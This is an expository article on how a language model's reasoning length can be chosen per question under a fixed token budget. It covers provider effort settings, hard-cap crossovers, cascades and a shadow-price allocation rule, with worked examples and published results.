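# Choosing how long a language model reasons on each question under a fixed token budget

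## Reasoning modes, token budgets and the choice between them

A large language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and the number of tokens in a response largely determines how long it takes and what it costs. Since late 2024 many models have been able to work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls these reasoning models and calls the intermediate text a reasoning trace. (He warns against taking "reasoning" literally: the word means only that the model writes out intermediate steps.)

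A trace can improve accuracy a great deal, but it can be very long. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The open model Seed-OSS-36B got 51.5% right with reasoning on, averaging about 13,500 tokens per problem, and 27.0% right with reasoning off, averaging 915 tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the longer response would cost 54 cents and the shorter one under 4 cents. The wait grows in the same proportion because the model generates tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, the longer response would take over two minutes and the shorter one about nine seconds. Users pay for all the extra text but never see most of it. In a sample billing record that Anthropic gives developers, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

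A system that has to answer many questions with a limited number of tokens must decide which questions get a long reasoning trace. An early version of this idea appeared in 2016 in Alex Graves's *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, in which a network learned how many internal steps to take on each input before producing an output. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that allocating the computation a language model uses while answering according to the difficulty of each prompt could be more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers to every prompt and keeping the best. OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models that same year. Hybrid models, which can either reason at length or answer directly, followed in 2025, so choosing how long to reason no longer meant choosing between two models. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for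 example, a change in the template around the user's message switches between the two modes, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1* page.

### How a developer sets the amount of reasoning

A reasoning mode is a setting that fixes how much a model reasons before it answers. Ning and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control: an on/off switch, a few named effort levels, and a numeric setting.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume work such as classification, still has a switch for reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Effort* guide, the model reasons by default, and developers can turn reasoning off at any effort level up to "high". Google's Gemini 4 Argon has low, medium and high effort levels instead of a switch.

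DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), is the clearest current example of a numeric control. It takes an integer from 1 to 100, which sets the relative amount of reasoning rather than a number of tokens, and reasoning can also be turned off. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide explains that the serving software writes the integer into the prompt, and the model has learned to reason more or less accordingly. DeepSeek reports that settings of 60 to 80 recover most of the accuracy of 100 with well under half the tokens.

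Some models, mostly older ones, also accept a limit in actual tokens. On Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud lets a developer set the maximum number of reasoning tokens. Google then introduced named levels with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Anthropic's newest models return an error if a request contains a reasoning budget in tokens. Much research assumes that developers can set a limit in tokens, so it may not carry over directly to the strongest commercial models.

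Developers also can no longer turn off reasoning in those models. OpenAI rejects requests that set the effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol to "none". Developers choose a level such as low or medium, and within each level the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The previous flagship had five levels, from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Claude Fable 5.2 similarly has five effort levels, with "high" as the default, and the model determines when and how much to reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Gemini 4 Argon also adjusts its reasoning to the request, with "medium" as the default level, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* guide.

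The leading open-weight models are Chinese. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the largest in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It has three reasoning levels, low, high and max, and Moonshot AI sets max as the default. Users can't turn reasoning off in K3 models, though they can in the older Kimi K2.6, according to Moonshot AI's comparison of the two.

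OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave part of the choice to the model. The developer sets how readily the model reasons, and the model determines how much to reason on each question, if at all. In documentation from July 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic wrote that its models skip reasoning on simple tasks at "low", may skip it on simple queries at "medium", almost always reason at "high" and always reason at the two levels above. Asking for less reasoning in the prompt has become less effective. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at "medium" or above, though it usually worked on the previous version.

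None of these levels sets a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and OpenAI says a single request may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The labels are also not comparable across providers, and sometimes not even for one model. DeepSeek's own service runs V4.1 Flash at 75 when a developer asks for "high", while vLLM runs the same weights at 50. For the earlier V4 Pro, the table in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide showed requests for "low" running at "high". Anyone who has to stay within a fixed token budget therefore needs to measure how many tokens each level uses on their own questions, or enforce a separate limit.

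### Three meanings of "token budget"

Papers use the word "budget" loosely. Ning and colleagues, for instance, call a baseline "Budget-Aware" that consists of the high, medium and low effort levels. "Budget" can mean at least three different limits, and a method that works under one of them can fail under another.

A hard cap limits the tokens of one response. The major providers all offer one, and it covers the reasoning and the answer together. When the count reaches the cap, generation stops, even if the model is still in the middle of its trace, and the user can end up paying for a response with no answer in it. OpenAI advises developers who are new to its reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Setting a lower cap does not make the model more concise: Google states that the cutoff leaves the model's allocation of reasoning unchanged. (This hurts long traces far more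 than direct answers, which can reverse the ranking of the two modes.)

An average budget limits the mean number of tokens per question, so one question may use far more than the mean as long as others use less. This suits an operator with a monthly bill and a large stream of questions. It is also the kind of budget that makes choosing between modes worthwhile, because tokens saved on one question can be used on another.

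A pool spent in sequence is a fixed stock of tokens that shrinks as the work goes on. Anthropic's *Task budgets* feature is a commercial example, meant for agents, models that carry out a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a command line. The model sees a running countdown of the tokens left. In Anthropic's example, an agent starts a security audit with 100,000 tokens. It uses 5,000 in the first step and 6,800 in the second, including 2,800 of tool output. The final report brings the total to 19,000, leaving 81,000. The countdown is advisory, so the model can exceed the budget, and Anthropic recommends also setting a hard cap on each request.

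A hypothetical example shows how the three kinds of budget differ. Suppose nine questions need 1,000 tokens each and a tenth needs 8,000. A hard cap of 2,000 per response cuts off the tenth, no matter how few tokens the others use. An average budget of 2,000 covers all ten, since their mean is 1,700. A pool of 20,000 is also large enough, but the system must allocate it without knowing what later questions will need. If it uses 2,000 tokens on each of the first nine questions, only 2,000 remain for the tenth.

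### The decision problem

Under an average budget, one line states the problem. Let $m(x)$ be the mode chosen for question $x$, let $p_m(x)$ be the probability that the model answers $x$ correctly in mode $m$, and let $c_m(x)$ be the number of tokens it then uses on average. The task is to find the rule $m$ that solves

$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_{m(x)}(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[c_{m(x)}(x)\big] \le B,$$

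where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the questions that the system receives and $B$ is the budget per question. A hard cap enters through $p$ and $c$, because it changes both the accuracy and the cost of every mode. With a pool spent in sequence, the rule must also depend on how many tokens remain.

Ning and colleagues define the choice of mode without a token budget constraint, and report accuracy and token use side by side. On Qwen3.5-9B, direct answers scored 42.4% at about 5,500 tokens per problem, while a prompt that let the model pick its own mode scored 47.6% at about 12,400. Which is better depends on the budget $B$. Only direct answers fit when $B$ is 6,000, while both options fit when $B$ is 13,000 and the prompt is more accurate.

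Most of the literature considers two modes: a short mode, which gives a direct answer or reasons briefly, and a long mode, which reasons at length. (Ning and colleagues call them "no_think" and "think".) The simplest rules, called fixed strategies, choose a mode without considering the question. One fixed strategy is to always use the long mode. Another is the random mixture, which sends a set share of questions, picked at random, to the long mode. Its average accuracy and token use lie on a straight line between those of the two modes. For example, Seed-OSS-36B reaches 27.0% accuracy with 915 tokens in the short mode and 51.5% with 13,500 tokens in the long mode. With an average budget of 5,000 tokens, a random mixture can use the long mode on about 32% of questions, for an expected accuracy of about 35%. Because the random mixture needs no information about any question, it is a useful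 baseline for testing methods that are supposed to use such information.

A router picks the reasoning mode for each question. It may be a separate classifier that reads the question first, a hand-written rule, or the model itself, as in the adaptive reasoning of GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Some routers wait until the model has started a short answer, then switch the question to the long mode if that answer looks unreliable.

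The oracle allocation is the upper limit for every router. It is the best assignment of modes within the budget when $p_m(x)$ and $c_m(x)$ are known for every question. Nobody knows these values in practice, so the oracle allocation serves only as a benchmark. It assumes knowledge of each mode's probability of being right, which is less information than knowing whether a particular run will be right. Running both modes once and keeping whichever was right therefore sets the limit too high, because it credits the router with answers that were right by chance.

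What a router should look for is the gain from reasoning, the rise in the probability of a correct answer when a question gets the long mode in place of the short one:

$$g(x) = p_{\text{long}}(x) - p_{\text{short}}(x).$$

A harder question does not necessarily gain more from longer reasoning. For example, a model might face two questions that each take 300 tokens in the short mode and 8,000 in the long mode, with a budget that allows one long trace. One question asks what a village baker charged for a loaf on a certain day in 1911, which is not in the model's training data. The model has a 1% chance of guessing the price in either mode. The other question is a seating puzzle with six guests, which the model solves 50% of the time in the short mode and 95% of the time in the long mode.

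The baker's price is by far the harder question, so a router that goes by difficulty gives it the long trace. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51. The oracle allocation gives the trace to the puzzle instead, which raises the expected number to 0.01 + 0.95 = 0.96. Choosing between the two at random gives 0.735, so a router that measures difficulty perfectly does worse than chance in this case.

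Difficulty often does track the gain from reasoning on easy questions, because the short mode already answers most of them correctly. On MATH500, a set of school-level competition problems, Ning and colleagues found Qwen3.5-9B slightly less accurate with reasoning (85.0%) than without it (86.8%), even though reasoning used more than five times as many tokens. On the much harder AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 70.0% with reasoning, a difference of only five problems in a set of 30. Difficulty is a poor guide to the gain on questions the model can't answer in either mode, since they are hard but reasoning doesn't help. Google describes Gemini as adjusting its effort to the complexity of the request, and the basic router in *HRBench* asks the model to rate how difficult a question is. Anthropic describes Claude as judging whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, which is closer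 to the right quantity, the gain from reasoning.

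## How a hard output limit changes which mode is better

Under a hard output limit, how much reasoning helps depends on the limit as well as the question. The answer comes after the reasoning trace, so a response that exceeds the limit loses its answer first.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how much this lowers accuracy. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model with a reasoning switch, on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the same cap on total output in each mode. At 512 tokens, the short mode got 93.1% right and used 152 tokens on average, while the long mode got 56.9% right and used 460. At 256 tokens, the short mode got 87.5% right and the long mode 18.0%, and the cap cut off 98.6% of the long responses.

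Even these figures overstate how well the long mode did. When a response stopped without an answer, the scoring script could use the last number in the text, which was sometimes correct. Counting every unfinished response as wrong would lower the long mode's score from 56.9% to about 37%.

### Finished and unfinished traces

Let $b$ be the cap, and let $F(b)$ be the share of questions on which the long mode finishes within $b$ tokens. Let $\alpha_c$ be its accuracy on those questions and $\alpha_t$ its accuracy on the questions where the cap cuts it off. Every response either finishes or doesn't, so

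$$\text{Acc}_{\text{long}}(b) = \alpha_c\,F(b) + \alpha_t\,\big(1 - F(b)\big).$$

On GSM8K at 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The other 62.6% did not finish, and the scoring script found a correct answer in 31.8% of them. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the measured score.

The match doesn't test the formula, because the formula is the law of total probability and its inputs come from the same run. It is more useful for showing where accuracy is lost, which here is almost entirely in the unfinished responses. It can also predict accuracy at an untested cap, but only if $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ stay roughly constant as the cap changes. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Nie and colleagues used values measured at 512 tokens to predict accuracy at 2,048 to within 0.8 points. On MATH-500,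 $\alpha_t$ rose from 17.8% to 36.5% between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and the prediction missed by about 12 points.

The accuracy among finished responses, $\alpha_c$, also changes, because responses to easy questions tend to finish first. On MATH-500 at 2,048 tokens, 17.8% of responses finished, and only 78.7% of those were right. The 99.0% on GSM8K is therefore not the accuracy the long mode would reach if every response finished.

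### The crossover budget

The crossover budget $b^*$ is the cap at which the long mode becomes as accurate as the short one. Setting the two accuracies equal and solving for $F$ gives

$$F(b^*) = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{short}}(b^*) - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ is close to zero, the right-hand side is roughly the short mode's accuracy divided by $\alpha_c$. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K that is 0.931 / 0.990, so about 94% of traces have to finish for the long mode to match the short mode. At a cap of 2,048 tokens, about 93% finished and the two modes tied, but the long mode used 744 tokens per question and the short mode used 153.

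Longer traces raise the crossover budget because a given share of them takes more tokens to finish. A more accurate short mode also raises it, because a larger share of the traces must then finish to match its accuracy. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Nie and colleagues' tests.

| Questions | Hard cap (tokens) | Short mode | Long mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
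| GSM8K | 2,048 | about 93% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 256 | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that harder tasks have later crossovers. MATH-500 fits that, with a crossover somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, although the long mode's lead at 4,096 is only 2.4 points and comes from one run. At 2,048 tokens, the long mode scored 44.0% in a run on a different type of GPU, against the 54.8% in the table. BIG-Bench Hard doesn't fit, because its questions are harder than GSM8K's for the short mode but its crossover comes earlier, between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. By the formula, it comes earlier because, with $\alpha_c$ at about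 95% and $\alpha_t$ at about 28%, only around 70% of traces have to finish for the long mode to match the short mode's 75% accuracy.

The results also varied widely across the five tasks included in the average. At a cap of 256 tokens, the short mode led 88.8% to 0.8% on a task of tracking objects through a series of swaps. At 2,048 tokens, the long mode led by about 30 points on questions about dates, while the short mode was still 3.7 points ahead on causal judgement. The better mode under a given cap can therefore depend on the kind of question, and a router could in principle use this to choose between them.

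The evidence that a hard output limit hurts larger models more is weaker than it looks, because the larger models also came from a newer series. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, the short mode led by 36.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter model, 77.7 points with a 9-billion one and 77.1 points with a 27-billion one. Nearly all of the increase is between the 8- and 9-billion models, where the series also changes from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. The median trace grew from 540 to 993 tokens between those two models. Nie and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B on small samples of GSM8K, and it behaved much like Qwen3-8B despite being four times the size. The short mode led by 38.3 points at 512 tokens, and the modes tied at 2,048.

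Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested Qwen3 models on programming tasks with a 32,000-token cap. They found that the share of traces that used up the whole cap fell as the models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. Longer traces raise the crossover budget, so a larger model raises it only if it writes longer traces.

For some models and questions, there may be no useful crossover. In a test of Qwen3.5-27B on 200 GSM8K questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the short mode scored 98.0% and the long mode 87.5%. Of the 147 long-mode traces that finished, 144 (98.0%) led to a correct answer. At that accuracy, the long mode would only tie the short mode even if every trace finished.

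In a replication on a second model family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.9% with a 256-token limit to 59.6% at 512 and 63.8% at 1,024, as more of its reasoning traces finished. This confirms that tight limits hurt reasoning, but the model has no built-in short mode, so the test can't show which mode is better.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, had already compared long and short modes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They created the short mode by starting each response with a fake trace, a single sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and letting the model continue from there. When a trace in the long mode reached the limit, they closed it and prompted for a final answer, which is more generous to that mode than just cutting off the response.

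The short mode still did better at tight limits, scoring 51.3% on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition with about 700 tokens, against 28.9% for the long mode. It stayed ahead up to roughly 3,000 tokens, and the long mode led at around 3,500. Missing answers therefore explain only part of the long mode's lower scores at tight limits, since an unfinished trace is often not enough to answer from. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, where the long mode led even at low limits. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because removing the trace barely shortened the output there.

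Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* and found that the best model size and prompt style also changed with the number of tokens allowed.

### Answering from an unfinished trace

A system can reserve tokens for the answer so that reasoning doesn't use them all. In split-budget generation, the model reasons up to one limit and answers under a second. If it is still reasoning when it reaches the first limit, the system ends the reasoning and the model answers from what it has written so far. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models use this kind of control, according to *Star Elastic* (2026).

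Nie and colleagues built it into a cascade, a sequence of attempts in which only the unresolved questions move on. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B first tries each question in the short mode with 512 tokens, and the system accepts the answer if the response finishes. Otherwise the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens. If that trace doesn't finish, the model reads it in a fresh short-mode call and answers in up to 256 tokens. Of the 500 questions, 216 stopped at the first step, and the model finished its reasoning trace on 127 more. The other 157 needed the final call, in which the model got about half of them right.

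| Method on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short mode, cap 2,048 | 68.4% | 585 |
| Short mode, cap 4,096 | 68.6% | 684 |
| Long mode, cap 4,096 | 71.0% | 2,567 |
| Cascade, reasoning and answer under one cap of 4,096 | 71.8% | 2,565 |
| Cascade, split budget of 4,096 + 256 | 74.0% | 2,401 |
| Cascade, split budget of 4,096 + 512, with a retry | 78.8% | 2,645 |
| Majority vote of five short answers, cap 1,024 each | 76.6% | 2,685 |

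The headline comparison is between the cascade, which scores 74.0%, and the short mode capped at 2,048 tokens, half the cascade's reasoning limit. The lower cap makes little difference, because the short mode gained only 0.2 points when Nie and colleagues ran it at 4,096 tokens. The cascade still leads by 5.4 points, but it uses 3.5 times as many tokens. It also beats a random mixture of the two modes at the 4,096-token cap, which would score about 70.8% using the same 2,401 tokens.

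Five short answers and a vote are a tougher rival. They beat the basic cascade and are statistically level with the improved one. The token counts also leave out the cost of rereading the trace, which adds about 1,286 input tokens per question to the improved version. (Combining the vote with the improved cascade gives 83.6%, so the two methods fail on partly different questions.)

On 64 questions whose reasoning traces were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, the separate answering call got 68.8% right, while extracting an answer from the cut-off text got 37.5%. The call's extra tokens don't fully explain the gain, because a model left in the long mode mostly uses extra tokens to keep reasoning and rarely produces an answer.

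But a very short reasoning trace can be worse than none. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 67.6% when it reasoned for up to 256 tokens and then answered in the short mode with up to 256 more. The short mode alone scored 87.0% with 256 tokens. The two passes together averaged 263 tokens, of which only about eight were for the answer. Apparently the model read the unfinished trace and stated a result, instead of working through the problem as it would have without the trace.

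In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from incomplete reasoning traces. During reinforcement learning, they cut every trace off at 1,000 tokens, allowed 1,000 more for the answer and rewarded correct answers. With 500 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, this training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 2.1% to 13.5%. Most of the improvement came from better answering, since the trained model scored 10.8% when it answered from the untrained model's traces.

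In programming, splitting the budget helped little without training. The original DeepCoder-14B stayed below 10% on LiveCodeBench with budgets under 4,000 tokens, even with separate limits. The trained version reached 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for each part. Without a limit, it averaged 11,145 tokens per response, down from the original's 17,815, with no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of limiting a trace, so it is still unknown whether a direct answer would have done better under the same caps.

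### The cascade against a short mode with enough room

On GSM8K the full cascade adds up to three rounds in which the model sees its previous answer and tries again, stopping when two answers in a row agree. It reaches 90.9% with about 288 tokens per question. Nie and colleagues compare this with the short mode at 256 tokens, which scores 87.5%, and the difference is highly significant. But the short mode at 512 tokens scores 93.1% with 152 tokens. A fixed strategy is more accurate than the cascade at about half the cost. (A one-round version does slightly better than the full cascade, with 91.4% at 204 tokens, and still loses.)

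The 256-token cap cut off 148 short answers, and the cascade treated those questions as hard, although most weren't. With 512 tokens, 99.7% of short answers finish, and the two scores imply that about 122 of the 148 would have been right. When the first attempt had 512 tokens, only 0.2% of questions went on to the long mode. The net effect was one more correct answer with a 2,048-token fallback and one fewer with a 1,024-token fallback.

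An adaptive method has to beat a fixed strategy whose cap is large enough, and raising the cap can add very few tokens to average use. Doubling the short mode's cap from 256 to 512 raised its mean use by only six tokens, because most answers had already finished. In a cap sweep in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none. In a second test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left 99.47% of 1,319 answers unchanged and added 2.9 tokens on average.

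A cascade can also be less accurate than the short mode if its escalation limit is too low. With Qwen3.5-27B, the cascade escalated 80 of 200 GSM8K questions to a trace of at most 512 tokens and got three of those 80 right. Its overall accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 67.5% for the short mode at 256 tokens.

The cascade treats natural stopping, where a response ends before it reaches the cap, as a sign that the answer is correct. In the long mode at 512 tokens, 99.0% of responses that stopped naturally were correct, compared with 31.8% of those that hit the cap. When Nie and colleagues sent 11.2% of GSM8K questions to the long mode, accuracy was 90.9% if they picked questions whose short answers had hit the cap and 85.0% if they picked at random.

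However, the cap itself causes much of the accuracy gap between finished and cut-off answers. In the short mode at 256 tokens, finished answers were right 94.4% of the time and cut-off answers about a third of the time. With 512 tokens, the model would answer about 82% of those cut-off questions correctly, which shrinks the gap from 62 points to 12.

Response length still predicts accuracy somewhat when no cap interferes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong even among those that finished well within the limit. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which covers ten models, shorter traces were more accurate even among attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't fully explain the pattern.

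Trace length is hard to turn into a rule. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length transferred worse to new kinds of question than any other signal. An operator would need to set a length threshold using their own questions.

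### Where the cap stops mattering

All of these reversals happen at tight caps. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven recent reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and forced an answer whenever a trace reached the limit. Average accuracy was 65.5% with 500 tokens of reasoning, 71.7% with 1,500, 75.0% with 4,000 and 76.8% with 16,000, compared with 76.9% for uncapped reasoning. The loss shrinks as the cap rises, mainly because fewer traces reach the limit. Stopping at 1,500 tokens cost 38% as much as the uncapped run, so a cap can still be worth using to save money if losing five points is acceptable.

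Without a reasoning trace, the same models averaged 53.4%, so even 500 tokens of reasoning were better than none here. One possible reason is that the short mode was weaker, since the models picked an option immediately instead of writing a brief worked solution, as Qwen3 does on GSM8K. A tight cap doesn't always favour the short mode in longer tasks either. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark that requires teams of models to coordinate, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

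Some models often fail to finish even under a generous cap. Twist and colleagues tested seven small open models on programming tasks, and for several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses used up all 32,000 tokens without producing an answer. Repetitive loops appeared in 94% of these failures. A looping trace won't finish under a larger cap, so $F(b)$ levels off below 1 and the long mode may never match the short mode. For such models, it can be better to turn reasoning off or force the model to stop reasoning and answer.

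Most of the crossovers in these studies fall between about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI advises new users of its reasoning models to leave free. An operator who can allow that many tokens for every response has little reason to worry about truncation. The long mode still uses more tokens, which matters under a budget on average tokens per question.

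## Dividing one token budget among many questions

Under an average budget, the best mode for one question depends on how much the others would gain from the same tokens.

### A price for each token

Putting a price on tokens turns this shared problem into separate ones. Suppose each token costs $\lambda$, measured in probability of a correct answer. The system then gives each question the mode that maximises

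$$p_m(x) - \lambda\, c_m(x).$$

With two modes, the long mode is the better choice when

$$\frac{g(x)}{c_{\text{long}}(x) - c_{\text{short}}(x)} > \lambda.$$

The left-hand side is the gain from reasoning per extra token. At a threshold of zero, every question on which reasoning helps gets the long mode. As the threshold rises, questions switch to the short mode, starting with those that gain least per token. The operator stops raising the threshold once the total token count fits the budget.

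It takes two lines to show that this is optimal. Let $P$ be the expected number of correct answers under the rule and $C$ the tokens it uses, and let $P'$ and $C'$ be the same quantities for any other assignment with $C' \le C$. The rule already gives every question its best value at the price $\lambda$, so $P' - \lambda C' \le P - \lambda C$. Rearranging gives $P' \le P - \lambda(C - C') \le P$, which means that no assignment using the same number of tokens or fewer can do better. (Mathematicians call $\lambda$ a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it a shadow price.)

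For example, four questions might each require 500 tokens in the short mode and 4,500 in the long mode, with a total budget of 10,000 tokens.

| Question | Short mode | Long mode | Gain | Gain per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.1125 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

Four short answers use 2,000 tokens, and switching a question to the long mode adds 4,000, so the budget covers two long traces. With any penalty between 0.010 and 0.050 per 1,000 tokens, B and D get the long traces. At 0.03, a long trace adds a penalty of 0.12, which is less than B and D each gain from it and more than A and C each gain.

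The expected number of correct answers is 2.72 when B and D get the long mode, 2.56 when the two hardest questions, C and B, get it, and 2.425 on average when the pair is chosen at random. Choosing by difficulty beats choosing at random here because B, one of the hardest questions, also happens to benefit from longer reasoning. It does worse than choosing B and D because a long trace adds only 0.04 on C, compared with 0.20 on D.

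Changing the price traces out the best result at each level of spending:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Long mode for | Tokens used | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1125 | none | 2,000 | 2.07 |
| 0.050 to 0.1125 | B | 6,000 | 2.52 |
| 0.010 to 0.050 | B, D | 10,000 | 2.72 |
| 0.005 to 0.010 | B, C, D | 14,000 | 2.76 |
| Below 0.005 | all four | 18,000 | 2.78 |

Real questions also differ in how many extra tokens the long mode needs, so the rule divides the gain by that number. A question that gains 0.15 from 1,000 extra tokens should get the long mode before B, which gains 0.45 from 4,000.

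Some budgets fall between two steps. With 12,000 tokens, the best fixed assignment is still B and D, which scores 2.72 and leaves 2,000 tokens unused. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, state that the price rule is an exact solution for any budget, but here their formula gives 2.74, which no fixed assignment reaches. Sending C to the long mode half the time, at random, does reach 2.74 and uses 12,000 tokens on average. At most one question ever needs to be randomized this way, so the gap is negligible in a large batch. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues also mix the assignments from two neighbouring prices.

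### Learning the rule from solved questions

Zhai and colleagues propose a method called solve-then-learn for using the price rule when the success probabilities are unknown. They first apply the rule to questions with known answers, then train a classifier to imitate the resulting choices on new questions.

Their version allocates sampled answers instead of reasoning length. Each question gets 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers, and the most common one is selected. They collected 48 responses to each of 200 competition problems from MATH and used them to estimate the accuracy of each option. They then searched for the $\lambda$ that met the budget. The search is simple because raising $\lambda$ can only move a question to an option with fewer answers, so total usage never rises with $\lambda$. The classifier, a set of decision trees, predicts each question's option mainly from features of its text,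 such as its length and how many numbers it contains.

For DeepSeek-V3 with a budget of three answers per question, they report these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Mean answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51.7% | 2.00 |
| Random | 53.4% | 2.98 |
| Learned classifier | 57.5% | 2.73 |
| Oracle allocation | 58.6% | 3.02 |

The 5.8-point lead over the fixed baseline overstates the classifier's advantage, because that baseline leaves a third of the budget unspent. It uses the largest option within the budget, and the options jump from two answers per question to four. The second answer also adds almost nothing to a majority vote, since two answers can only agree or tie. With one answer per question, the fixed baseline scores 51.8%. The random baseline spends the whole budget, and the classifier beats it by 4.1 points with slightly fewer answers.

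It is also doubtful that these results come from new questions. Zhai and colleagues describe an 80/20 split between training and test data, but don't say whether the main results cover only the test questions. In those results, the classifier matches the oracle's choice on 91–99% of questions, compared with 82% in a separate comparison of classifiers on random splits. The main accuracies also vary by only about 0.1 points between random seeds, while scores on 40 test questions would normally vary by several points. One of the classifier's most important features is called "single_pass_acc", and if the name is accurate, computing it requires the correct answer.

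In the comparison on random splits, which pools three models and three budgets, the classifier scored 52.9% with 2.17 answers per question. Another classifier that always chose one answer scored 47.8% and matched the oracle's choice 75% of the time. Even this test may be too easy, because each question appears nine times in the pooled data. Unless Zhai and colleagues split the data by question, most of the test questions were also in the classifier's training data.

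With a budget of three answers per question, the oracle allocated only one answer to 69% of the MATH questions for DeepSeek-V3. Going from one answer to 16 raised accuracy by 5.2 points on the easiest of the three difficulty levels, 7.2 points on the middle one and 2.9 points on the hardest. On GSM8K, where one answer is right 94.6% of the time, the oracle used only 1.77 answers per question even with no penalty for using more.

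The gain from treating questions differently depends on the mix of questions. In *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024), Mehul Damani and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each question would benefit from more samples. According to Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, the method saved 0–10% on a full set of chat prompts and 25–40% on a subset that combined the prompts with the lowest and highest variance.

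### Why the hardest questions should get few attempts

For repeated attempts, a short calculation shows which questions deserve more. Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. After $k$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$. One more attempt helps only if the first $k$ all failed and the new one succeeds, so it adds

$$\Delta(p, k) = p(1-p)^k.$$

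After $k$ attempts at a question, one more attempt raises the chance of solving it most when each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1/(k+1)$. After three attempts, a fourth adds 0.105 to that chance at $p = 0.25$. It adds only 0.0009 at $p = 0.9$, because the model has almost certainly solved the question already, and 0.0097 at $p = 0.01$, because the fourth attempt will probably fail too.

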